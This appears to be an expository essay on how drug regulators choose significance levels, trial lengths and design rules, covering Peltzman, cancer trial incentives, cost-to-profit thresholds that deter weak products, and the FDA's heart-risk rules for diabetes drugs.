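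Both sets of data support the prediction for long testing. Among the larger companies, error rates after long development fell as company size increased. In the foreign withdrawals data, a typical increase in company size was associated with an error rate about 9 percentage points lower. The results for short testing are much weaker. In the label data, larger companies had more errors in a group of only 18 drugs, but the effect disappeared when a longer time limit expanded the group to 34. The foreign withdrawals data showed no clear effect.

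The data are thin for such a specific prediction, and a company may withdraw a drug for commercial reasons. The result for long testing would also fit McClellan's model, because a regulator would most need to keep smaller companies with higher costs from quitting. Carpenter and Ting's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### What happened after the 1962 drug law

The best-known estimate of how much innovation a strict standard prevents comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 drug law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring magazine profile, Peltzman concluded that the law and the FDA's enforcement of it had halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share of ineffective drugs. He also estimated that weaker competition cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and that the sickness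 and death the missing drugs could have prevented cost another $300–400 million a year.

An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, puts the average number of innovative new drugs at 50 a year in 1955–60 and 17 a year in 1965–70. By 1976, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s.

Peltzman's finding on ineffective drugs is the most damaging to the law. A higher cutoff should keep out more bad drugs than good ones, which should raise the average quality of new drugs. If the law only made testing more expensive, companies would abandon good and bad drugs alike and average quality would stay about the same, which looks closer to what Peltzman found.

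The first of two serious objections is that the law was not the only thing that changed. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and drug research might have slowed anyway after the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. Before-and-after figures cannot separate these causes. A comparison with an industry not subject to the law, such as Britain's, would be more convincing.

The second objection, which Reason expected from the FDA's defenders, is that consumers' choices are not a good guide to whether a drug works. This is a reasonable objection, since the case for requiring trials is that patients and doctors often cannot tell from experience whether a drug has helped. If they can't, a drug's continued sales are poor evidence that it works.

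*Peltzman Revisited* (2022) examines more recent changes in regulation. After Congress renewed the programme of fees for generic drugs in 2017 and barriers to manufacturing fell, more companies entered the market and prices dropped. The study finds that this discourages innovation, as expected when approval of a new drug becomes less valuable, but that the benefit to consumers from lower prices outweighs the loss. It also finds that accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. However, delay is unusually harmful in a pandemic, so the vaccine result is weak evidence of how strict the standard should be for an ordinary drug.

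### Long trials and missing cancer research

Cancer research offers better evidence, because the time needed to prove that a treatment works varies greatly between patients. Companies must usually show that a cancer drug helps people live longer, which takes much longer when the patients already have good prospects. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early-stage cancer.

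A long trial costs the company more and leaves fewer years of protected sales after approval, since the patent usually starts to run when the company invents the drug. Companies may also care too little about distant profits.

Budish and colleagues collected cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and matched them to 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. They used five-year survival as a guide to how long a trial would need to run. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where the survival rate was about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not, where it was about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials.

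This pattern alone doesn't show that long trials deter research. Treatments for early cancers might be harder to improve on, or patients might be less willing to pay for new ones. Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as blood cell counts that predicts survival and is available sooner. Among these cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers with poor survival, for which trials would have been short anyway, had about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

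In the same study, when survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the number of private trials fell by a further 4.4%. Some of the decline is reasonable, since anyone would prefer a quicker project, all else equal, but companies avoided long trials more than public funders did. Funding information was missing for about half the trials, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The history of cancer prevention is consistent with this, since each of the six preventive drugs or vaccines that the FDA had approved relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

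From the comparison with blood cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the time to market by one year would increase research investment by 7–23%. They also estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. That figure includes the benefit of faster research itself, so it overstates the loss from companies' particular reluctance to run long trials. It also depends on research investment in other cancers responding to shorter trials as it did in blood cancers.

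These results suggest that the length of a required trial can matter as much as its pass mark. A valid surrogate endpoint lets a regulator shorten the trial without accepting weaker evidence, but a surrogate that fails to predict survival would lead it to approve drugs that do not help patients. The regulator can also let the company start selling before the long trial ends. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues argue that without this option, companies might never run final trials for slow-progressing diseases.

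## Choosing a significance level that deters weak products

The cost of testing makes companies abandon good drugs, but it also lets the regulator keep out companies that know their drug is worthless. Such a company can pass a trial only by luck, and it won't pay for the trial if its chance of passing is too small. The regulator sets that chance when it chooses the significance level.

Suppose that a trial costs *C* and that approval brings a profit of *R*, before subtracting the cost of the trial. If the significance level is *α*, a company with a worthless drug wins approval with probability *α* and gains *αR* − *C* on average. It stays away only if this is negative, which means that

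*α* < *C*/*R*.

If the trial costs $20 million and the profit is $1 billion, the limit is 2%.

| Requirement | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Average income ($ million) | Cost of testing ($ million) | Average gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 5% | 5% | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| One trial at 2.5% | 2.5% | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| One trial at 1% | 1% | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Two simultaneous trials at 2.5% each | 0.0625% | 0.6 | 40 | −39.4 |

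A single trial at the usual 2.5% level just fails to deter the company from testing a weak product. Two trials, which the FDA has traditionally asked for, clearly deter it. Even if the company ran and paid for the second trial only after passing the first, it would lose about $19.9 million on average.

The mix of drugs in trials changes abruptly when the significance level crosses the limit above which testing worthless drugs is profitable. Suppose that for every drug that works there are 20 worthless ones whose owners would test them if it were profitable, and that trials have 80% power. At a level of 2.1%, all of the worthless drugs enter trials and make up about 34% of approvals. At 1.9%, none of them enter and every approved drug works. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* uses the same mix in an example with a 5% level, where 56% of approved drugs are worthless if profits are high enough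 to make testing them worthwhile.

### A test that works by keeping products out

Tetenov (2016) derived this rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing* to explain why regulators first cap the risk of a false approval, usually at a conventional level, and only then try to reduce the risk of a false rejection. Under standard theories of decision-making, they would weigh the two risks against each other.

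*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov 2014), an earlier version of the paper, shows that to justify the usual 5% level, every false approval would have to be 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If the harm also depends on how much better or worse the new treatment is, the factor rises to 102. A regulator that considered false approvals three times as bad would choose a level of about 34%.

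Tetenov's explanation is that companies consider the rules when deciding whether to test. A very cautious regulator might want to avoid an average loss whatever mix of products it faces. If companies tested their products regardless of the rules, this regulator would have to reject everything, since any test lets some bad products through. But with a significance level just below *C*/*R*, companies with bad products choose not to test, so the regulator can safely approve whatever passes. A much stricter level would fail more good products without adding protection.

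Such caution is reasonable if bad ideas are almost unlimited. As Tetenov points out, anyone could think up thousands of useless education reforms. The regulator also never sees the companies it has deterred, so it can't easily find out how many there are. If it has a reliable estimate of that number, it should set the level slightly above *C*/*R*. The only additional products companies would then test do very slight harm, while every good product gets a better chance of approval. As the expected share of bad products approaches 100%, the best level falls to *C*/*R*.

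Repeated attempts don't defeat the rule, because the company pays for each trial. If one attempt loses money on average, so do ten.

The cost of testing is itself part of the deterrent. Tetenov considers companies that know exactly how good their products are and can choose how much to spend on testing. If good products earn more than worthless ones, the regulator could ignore the data and approve any product whose company spends as much on testing as a worthless product would earn. In practice the data matter because companies are rarely so certain of their products' quality.

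### Estimates for real drugs

*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, a set of lecture slides by Tetenov (2017), applies the rule to final-stage drug trials, which cost $119.2 million on average. The slides estimate the profit from approval at $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, because a study of sales had found that profits and research spending were about equal. Dividing the trial cost by this profit gives a maximum significance level of 14.9%, so even a fairly lax test would deter bluffing with an average drug. Drugs in the top tenth had sales 5.5 times the average, which lowers the limit for them to 2.7%.

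A company counting on luck to get a weak product approved would run a small, cheap trial, so average costs overstate what it would spend. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* therefore assumes a total cost of only $50 million. It calculates what a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Gain if approval is worth $1 billion | Gain if worth $10 billion | Gain if worth $100 billion |
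|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both positive | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, at least one positive | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

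These figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive. But they show that a looser standard affects more than the drugs already in trials, because some of the huge stock of drugs that companies have abandoned could become worth testing. Proposals to loosen the significance level for particular diseases often ignore this effect.

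### Licences that grow with the evidence

No single significance level suits every drug. If a trial costs $20 million, the highest level that deters weak products is 20% for a drug worth $100 million, 2% for one worth $1 billion and 0.2% for one worth $10 billion. The regulator could set a separate level for each drug, but it would need to know how much profit each drug would make, and a company that wanted an easy test would claim its market was small.

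In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Stephen Bates and three co-authors propose a way round this. Before the trial, the company chooses a licence that caps its earnings for each possible result. The regulator accepts any licence under which a worthless drug would, on average, earn no more than the trial costs.

For a $20 million trial, a company could propose capping its earnings at $250 million after a good result and $1 billion after an excellent one. If a worthless drug has a 4% chance of a good result and a 1% chance of an excellent one, it would earn at most $10 million + $10 million = $20 million on average. This would no more than cover the cost of the trial, so the company could not expect to profit from testing a drug it knows is worthless.

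The permitted profit divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value, or betting score. In effect, the company bets the trial's $20 million cost against the claim that its drug is worthless. If the claim is true, the odds are at best fair and the company can't expect to make money, whichever licence it picks. If the drug works, good results are more likely than the odds assume, and the bet pays off. The score also measures the strength of the evidence. A score of 50 permits the company to earn $1 billion on its $20 million, and a worthless drug has at most a 1 in 50 chance of scoring that high.

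A company that wants the highest average profit would choose an all-or-nothing licence. It would choose a test at the 2% level if its market were worth $1 billion, and at the 10% level if its market were worth $200 million. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market, because a company with a $10 billion market that chose the 10% test could earn no more than $200 million. The limits on earnings should rarely hurt companies with effective drugs, since their e-values typically grow exponentially with the number of patients and soon allow them to earn the full value of the market.

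The FDA does not control drug prices or profits, so it could not enforce these licences. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) points to a possible substitute, in which the trial's outcome determines how widely a company may market its treatment. A regulator could allow sales to a small group of patients after a good result and to everyone after an excellent one.

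### Companies that are unsure of their own drugs

A company may pursue a drug that it believes has only a very small chance of working if the market is large enough. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) shows what the regulator can infer from a company's decision to run a trial.

Suppose again that a trial costs $20 million and approval brings $1 billion in profit, with a 1% significance level and 80% power. If the drug has a chance *g* of working, the company's average income in millions is 800*g* + 10(1 − *g*), which covers the trial's cost when *g* is at least about 1.3%. Of 10,000 drugs with that chance, about 127 work, and 101 of these pass, along with about 99 of the worthless ones. Nearly half of the approved drugs are therefore worthless, even though the significance level is half the 2% limit.

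The next table gives the worst case for several levels.

| Requirement | Lowest chance of working at which a company tests | Largest possible share of worthless drugs among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One trial at 2% | 0 | 100% |
| One trial at 1% | 1.3% | 49% |
| One trial at 0.5% | 1.9% | 25% |
| One trial at 0.1% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Two simultaneous trials at 2.5% each | 6.2% | 1.5% |

The regulator in the baseline example breaks even when half of the approved drugs are bad, so here it would need a level of about 1% instead of 2%. In general, Shi and colleagues find that the level needs to be stricter than *C*/*R* when companies are unsure.

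Tetenov reaches a more lenient conclusion, that *C*/*R* can still be safe when companies are unsure. In Tetenov's model, borderline products do no harm, and harmful products are less likely to pass. In the model of Shi and colleagues, however, a product that passes at the full rate *α* can also do serious harm, for example if it is a useless drug with bad side effects.

Tetenov's result also requires that profits do not rise too steeply with quality. In one counterexample, a product earns nothing if it is harmful, 1 if it is neutral and 10 if it is good, and a trial costs 0.5. A company that believes its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being good gains 0.34 on average by testing it, while the regulator loses 0.06. A company hoping for a blockbuster drug faces a similar gamble.

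Most companies dislike risk, which makes them easier to deter. A 2% chance of $1 billion is worth less than $20 million to a company that worries about losing its stake. Shi and colleagues estimate how much risk aversion helps, assuming that a trial costs $200 million, the company starts with $5 billion, and a worthless drug earns $800 million if approved. The table shows the largest possible share of worthless drugs among approvals.

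| Rule | Profit from an effective drug | Company indifferent to risk | Highly risk-averse company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both positive | $1 billion | 0.25% | 0.23% |
| Two trials, both positive | $50 billion | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| One trial at a stricter level | $1 billion | 2% | 1.9% |
| One trial at a stricter level | $50 billion | 56% | 31% |
| Two trials, at least one positive | $1 billion | 20% | 19% |
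| Two trials, at least one positive | $50 billion | 94% | 84% |

Risk aversion makes the most difference for very profitable drugs, but the loosest rule fails to deter weak products even when companies are risk-averse. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might relax the level for less lucrative drugs. A regulator that underestimates companies' fear of losses may set a level so strict that nobody runs a trial. If it overestimates that fear, companies again have reason to test weak products, and a company close to bankruptcy may even welcome the gamble.

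### The cost of too strict a level

Chen and colleagues also count the good products that fail their trials or that companies never test. In their model, products vary in effectiveness and each company chooses how many patients to enrol. At a critical significance level, a company whose product is exactly as good as the existing treatment breaks even.

Below the critical level, only companies with better products run trials, so there are no false approvals. Raising the level within this range brings in more good products and reduces false rejections, which include good drugs that companies never test. Above the critical level, every company with a better product already takes part. Raising the level further continues to reduce false rejections, but companies with worse products also enter, so false approvals increase. The regulator therefore never does better with a level below the critical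 one, however harmful it considers false approvals.

As the significance level rises towards the critical one, companies with only slightly better products start running trials, and many of these fail. The regulator's records may therefore show a higher failure rate among good products in trials, even though more good products win approval.

Using public data on costs and revenues, Chen and colleagues find that a 5% level is about right for cancer and heart drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%. They argue that stricter levels can keep out effective drugs that are cheap or treat rare diseases.

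The cancer estimate is probably too lenient. It uses a typical fixed cost of about $650 million, which includes research that a company has already paid for by the time it decides whether to run a final trial. If the trial itself costs $50 million, the limit for a $5 billion drug is 1%.

But strict levels make trials harder to justify for products with small markets. Keeping 80% power while tightening the level from 2.5% to 0.2% takes about 76% more patients. If costs rise in proportion, a $20 million trial would cost $35 million. A company that thinks its drug has an even chance of working would then need a market worth about $88 million to justify the trial, up from $48 million.

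A looser level for all drugs would help these companies, but it would also encourage bluffing in the most lucrative markets. Chen and colleagues reply that an ineffective drug would rarely earn so much, because doctors and safety monitoring would expose it. Their reply relies on the same doubtful assumption as Peltzman's finding on ineffective drugs, that a drug's use on the market reveals whether it works.

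Governments can also change applicants' costs and profits instead of the significance level. Tetenov gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which tried to make trials cheaper and approval more valuable for drugs that treat rare diseases.

### The cheapest way to bluff

A worthless drug passes with probability *α* no matter how many patients take part, so a company that knows its drug is worthless will run the smallest trial the regulator accepts. If it can cut the trial's cost from $20 million to $5 million, the highest *α* that still deters it falls from 2% to 0.5%.

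Testing several outcomes in one trial also makes it cheaper to seek approval for a weak product, because the company gets extra chances of success for the cost of one trial. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the right correction for multiple testing depends on how trial costs are structured. If a trial costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, the regulator should set a stricter significance level for each one. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed.

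The problem is worse where tests are cheap compared with the value of approval. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the cost-to-profit rule to companies that supply AI models. Once the significance level *α* exceeds *C*/*R*, the cost of a test divided by the profit from approval, every company whose model breaks the requirement applies, and a share *α* of them win approval. If a test cost $10,000 and approval were worth $10 million, the level would have to be below 0.1% to deter these companies.

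The regulator can tie the significance level to what each company spends on its trial, which still deters weak products when companies design their own trials. Or it can keep one level and refuse to count trials below a minimum size, so that seeking approval for a weak product stays expensive.

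## Requiring minimum power and other features of the test

A minimum trial size is a design rule, a requirement on the test itself that applies whatever the result. Approval cutoffs and significance levels are outcome rules, which set the result a test must produce. If a regulator uses only outcome rules, the applicant chooses the test's design and so determines how strong the evidence from a passing result is.

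Suppose two companies each pass a trial at the 2.5% significance level, and each drug had a 0.3 prior probability of being good. If the first company's trial had 90% power, its drug is good with probability 0.94. If the second company's trial had 30% power, the probability is only 0.84. The probabilities differ because a good drug was three times as likely to pass the first trial as the second, while a worthless drug was equally likely to pass either.

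| Power | Share of drugs that pass | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail | Regulator's payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 11% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Low power hurts the regulator mainly because good drugs fail their trials. The company loses those approvals too, so it usually wants a powerful trial when it is trying to show a benefit. The exceptions are companies short of patients or money, and companies that know their drug doesn't work, since such a drug is as likely to pass a small trial by chance as a large one.

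The regulator could deal with low power here without a design rule by stating its cutoff as a posterior probability. With a cutoff of 0.9, it would accept the first company's result and reject the second's. But the regulator and a company may disagree about the prior, whereas anyone can check how many patients a trial enrolled.

### When the test looks for harm

In a safety test, the applicant's incentive is reversed. Suppose 30% of products are harmful and the regulator approves every product whose trial finds no statistically significant harm. Trials wrongly flag 2.5% of harmless products. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 applications.

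| Power to detect the harm | Harmless products approved | Harmful products approved | Share of approved products that are harmful | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 683 | 30 | 4% | 71% |
| 60% | 683 | 120 | 15% | 80% |
| 30% | 683 | 210 | 24% | 89% |
| 2.5% | 683 | 293 | 30% | 98% |

The trial in the last row flags harmful and harmless products equally often, so its result is no evidence of whether a product is harmful, yet running it almost guarantees approval. Weak trials also cost less.

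A regulator that takes low power into account does better than this, but may still gain nothing. Suppose that approving a harmless product is worth 1 and approving a harmful one is worth −3, so that the regulator approves when the probability that a product is harmless is at least 0.75. The company then chooses a trial with about 24% power, because a clean result from it raises that probability from 0.70 to exactly 0.75. The company wins approval 91% of the time and the regulator's payoff is zero, as in the baseline example. With 90% power, the regulator's payoff would be 0.59 per application.

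Real trials can miss harms in the same way. In a background paper, the FDA (2018) describes five trials of the diabetes drug muraglitazar in which 13 of 2,374 patients on the drug developed heart failure, against 1 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. The estimated risk was more than seven times as high, but the difference just missed statistical significance. A regulator looking only for significant differences would have found no problem with heart failure. (Deaths, heart attacks and strokes, taken together, were significantly more common on the drug.)

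Requiring 90% power helps only if the regulator also states the size of harm the trial must be able to detect. A trial that records 35 heart attacks and strokes has 90% power to detect a tripling of the risk but only 12% power to detect a 30% increase, which could matter far more if millions of people take the drug.

### Ruling out a stated size of harm

The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. The regulator specifies an increase in risk that it will not accept and presumes that the drug causes that increase until the trial shows otherwise, so too little evidence counts against the applicant.

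The usual measure is the risk ratio, the rate of harmful events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1.3 means a 30% higher rate on the drug. A trial reports its estimate of this ratio with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. To pass, the company must show that the upper end of this range is below the regulator's limit.

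With two equal groups and *D* events in total, the upper end is approximately the estimate multiplied by

exp(3.92/√*D*).

With 35 events, this factor is 1.94, so even a trial that finds no difference in risk cannot rule out a 90% increase. The factor falls to 1.43 with 122 events and 1.17 with 611. The next table compares the old burden of proof with the new one.

| Events in the trial | Chance that a drug raising risk by 30% shows no significant harm | Chance that a harmless drug rules out a 30% increase | Chance that a harmless drug rules out an 80% increase |
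|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 88% | 12% | 41% |
| 122 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 611 | 10% | 90% | Over 99% |

Under the old burden of proof, a company with a harmful drug does best with a small trial. A company with a harmless drug needs a large trial to pass under the new one, so the regulator doesn't have to specify the size. A drug that raises the risk by the stated amount has only a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the trial.

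A company can still benefit from running the trial badly. Suppose a drug raises risk by 80% while patients take it, but patients spend half of the trial off the drug. The trial then measures an increase of about 40%, and with 122 events the chance of ruling out an 80% increase rises from 2.5% to about 28%. Large trials don't solve this problem, so the regulator also needs rules on how the company conducts the trial.

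### The heart-risk rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA adopted this approach in 2008. Until then, companies had won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, typically in trials lasting three to six months. But diabetes also raises the risk of heart disease, and a 2007 analysis of 42 trials had linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a 43% higher risk of heart attack.

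Trials from that period could provide little evidence about such risks because they enrolled few of the patients most likely to have a heart attack. In the main trials of saxagliptin, between 3% and 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease, according to the FDA. The main trials of liraglutide excluded people with significant heart disease.

In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA asked companies to rule out harm to the heart in two stages. Before approval, the upper end of the confidence interval for heart risk had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, the company generally needed no further heart trial. Most of the agency's outside advisers had considered a limit of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable.

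For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of success, the company needs about 122 events to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. The FDA required companies to rule out 1.3 only after approval, so they could sell the drug while they collected most of the evidence. This exposed patients to some risk, because a drug that raised heart risk by 30% had about a 44% chance of passing the first stage with 122 events.

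The guidance also contained design rules:

- Companies should include older patients and those with advanced diabetes or kidney problems.
- The trials would probably have to last at least two years.
- An independent committee should decide which events counted as heart attacks, strokes or heart deaths, without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

These rules supported the numerical limits. High-risk patients have more events, so a trial needs fewer patients, and they are also the people who would take the drug. The independent committee made it harder for a company to obscure the difference between the groups by counting events carelessly or with bias.

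The FDA did not treat meeting the limits as sufficient either. It warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval were below 1.8. A trial would need about 460 events to produce that result, and the lower end of the interval would be 1.25, which is strong evidence of harm.

### What the rule cost and what it found

Companies had to run much larger trials. The saxagliptin heart trial enrolled 16,492 patients and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. The pre-approval semaglutide trial, which aimed only to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8 or higher, enrolled 3,297 patients and was to continue until at least 122 events occurred. By comparison, *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) uses a median of 300 patients for final-stage drug trials and a median cost of $41,000 per patient. At that price, the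 saxagliptin trial would have cost about $680 million, although a trial that mainly counts heart attacks and strokes may well cost less per patient.

By October 2018, companies had completed heart trials of eight drugs. The FDA reported that none had shown excess risk, and some had reduced risk. The FDA approved Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of death from heart disease in people with type 2 diabetes, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Short trials in healthier patients would have been very unlikely to find this benefit.

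Eight clean results are weaker evidence against the rule than they may seem. Even if one new diabetes drug in ten raised heart risk, all eight drugs would be safe 43% of the time. Companies may also have abandoned drugs that they expected to fail, in which case the rule prevented harm that nobody could observe. But the results make it unlikely that harmful drugs were very common. If three in ten were harmful, the chance of eight safe ones would be 6%.

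The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. Its advisers wanted plenty of safety data before approval, but thought that the agency should require later trials only if earlier ones gave cause for concern. In a replacement draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the agency dropped the two limits and set minimum amounts of testing instead:

- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in final-stage trials
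- at least 1,500 patients treated for one year and 500 for two years
- at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with heart disease and 600 over the age of 65

The new approach is almost entirely a design rule. If 1.5% of patients a year had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of heart disease, and the comparison group were equally large, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would correspond to about 120 events across both groups. That is roughly enough to rule out an 80% increase in risk, but far too few to rule out a 30% increase. The FDA also decides which results are bad enough for rejection. For drugs that show warning signs, the draft keeps the older approach, under which the agency may ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk.

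### Requiring a minimum expected benefit

A regulator can also judge a design as a whole, without separate rules on size, power and length. Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose that the regulator calculate, before the trial, how much patients would gain on average from the decisions the trial would lead to. It would allow any design that reached a stated minimum and reject all others. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) presents this minimum as a possible check on applicants that disclose all their data but choose the design that suits them best.

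In the baseline example, this average gain is the regulator's payoff per application. If the minimum is 0.20, the applicant's best test passes all 300 good drugs and 100 of the 700 bad ones, so a drug that passes has a posterior of 0.75. The regulator gets the same result as if it had committed to a cutoff of 0.75, but it isn't tempted to relent later, because it applies the minimum to the protocol before there are any results and can then approve whenever approval looks worthwhile. Like a single cutoff, a single minimum cannot suit every company. A company whose tests are at most 80% accurate can offer an average gain of at most 0.10, so the regulator would never clear its design.

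Adusumilli and Vemulapati work out a company's behavior in a more realistic model. The drug's effect can take any value, and the company and the regulator share a bell-shaped prior over that effect. Evidence arrives gradually, each patient costs the same, and the company gains a fixed sum from approval. The company chooses how to divide patients between the treatments and when to stop.

The company and the regulator agree on how to divide patients between treatments. Both want to learn the drug's effect as cheaply as possible, so the company assigns patients in proportion to how much outcomes vary under each treatment. If outcomes vary twice as much on the drug as on the alternative, two thirds of the patients should receive the drug. The regulator therefore doesn't need to control this choice.

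They disagree about when to stop the trial. The company stops fairly quickly after good results but continues longer after bad ones, hoping they will improve. As evidence accumulates, it becomes willing to stop at a smaller estimated benefit, eventually one barely above zero. The minimum limits the company's advantage from controlling the design but does not remove it.

In a numerical example, Adusumilli and Vemulapati set the minimum at the expected benefit of a standard trial with 300 patients. They estimate the prior from a large database of past trials and assume that approval alone is worth $46.3 million to the company, apart from any profit that depends on how well the drug works. The company can then meet the minimum with 48% fewer patients on average, saving nearly $6 million. If the regulator instead raised the minimum until trials again averaged 300 patients, the expected benefit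 to patients would rise by only 3.2%, so flexible stopping mostly saves companies money.

The regulator needs a credible prior, but it does not need to know the company's costs or profits, as it would if it set the significance level at the cost-to-profit ratio. Past trials can supply a prior for a new drug in a familiar class, but they are a poor guide to the first drug of its kind. The model's regulator also approves any drug with a positive expected effect. It would need to require a larger expected effect if the drug were expensive or had side effects that the measured outcome missed.

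### Paying part of the cost of a flexible trial

Design rules make testing more expensive, which may deter companies with promising products. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that keeps a strict outcome rule, lets the company test in stages and refunds part of the cost if the product is approved.

The company chooses the size of each trial, and both sides see the result. The regulator converts each result into an e-value, the betting score described earlier, and multiplies the scores together. It approves the product once the combined score reaches 20. A product below the required standard has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score, even though the company can decide after each trial whether to run another.

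In their example, an antibiotic cures 65% of patients and the required standard is 50%. The company doesn't know the true rate and considers every rate equally likely. It can run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each, at $48.9 million per trial plus $66,000 per patient, and approval is worth $240 million to it. In a first trial of 200 patients, at least 128 would have to recover for immediate approval. Four full trials would cost about $248 million, more than approval is worth.

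If approval is worth $2 billion to society, the best refund is 10.8% of the company's costs. Compared with no refund, this makes the company about 22% less likely to give up and raises the benefit to society by about 5.5%. Testing in stages has a much larger effect. The staged procedure with a refund yields 50–60% more benefit than a single trial of up to 800 patients with no refund, and over 35% more than the same trial with the best refund.

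These gains depend on the generous assumption that society gains the full $2 billion from every approval, even if the product is no better than the standard. In the model, only the 5% limit restrains bad approvals. The regulator must also know what approval is worth to the company. The figures are therefore a better guide to the value of flexible testing than to the right size of a subsidy.

### When sellers choose how hard the test is

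Minimum standards can also help where no regulator approves the product. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose a test of their product and may hide the result. Buyers cannot tell a hidden failure from a test that produced no usable result, so they pay an average price for all products without a certificate.

Unlike the applicant in the baseline example, sellers in this market prefer accurate tests, but they make the tests too easy to pass. A seller wants a certificate whenever its product is worth more than buyers would pay without one, so it sets the pass mark at that price. Products that barely pass are then worth little more than that price, yet they sell for the average value of everything that passed.

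Suppose that quality is evenly spread between 0 and 100 and that one test in five produces no usable result. Sellers choose a pass mark of about 31, so certified products are worth 65 on average and the rest 31. The most informative pass mark is about 57. At that mark, certified products are worth 78 on average and the rest 35, and the mark is halfway between these two averages. Raising the mark to 57 means that prices reflect 51% of the variation in quality, up from 35%.

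DeMarzo and colleagues find that a higher minimum standard has a second benefit when testing is costly. Fewer sellers pay for a test, so society spends less on certification while buyers learn more. This finding depends on buyers correctly inferring what a missing certificate means. It also concerns the accuracy of prices, so it doesn't directly show how strict a regulator should be when a bad product can kill people.

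### How much testing is worth having

The best evidence on this question comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly hospital data on prices and purchases from 2004 to 2013 to compare the United States, where makers had to show that a stent was safe and effective, with the European Union, where they only had to show that it performed safely.

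European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it about ten months earlier. But Americans knew more about their stents, because makers had published a trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States and 20% of those sold only in Europe. The American trials averaged 1,313 patients and the European ones 280, and the extra patients added about nine months.

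To see whether the extra testing was useful, Grennan and Town looked at stents already on sale in Europe. Doctors' use of the stents undergoing American trials became steadier over time and rose on average, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern, although doctors had been equally uncertain about both groups at the start. Doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

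They then estimated how long trials should be, weighing better information against delay, cost and fewer products. The best length was at least 16–17 months longer than Europe required, and was statistically indistinguishable from the American requirement. Longer trials would have raised the total benefit to European patients and producers by 3–7%. Europe was already benefiting from American testing, and would have lost 6.4% if the United States had relaxed its rules to the European level.

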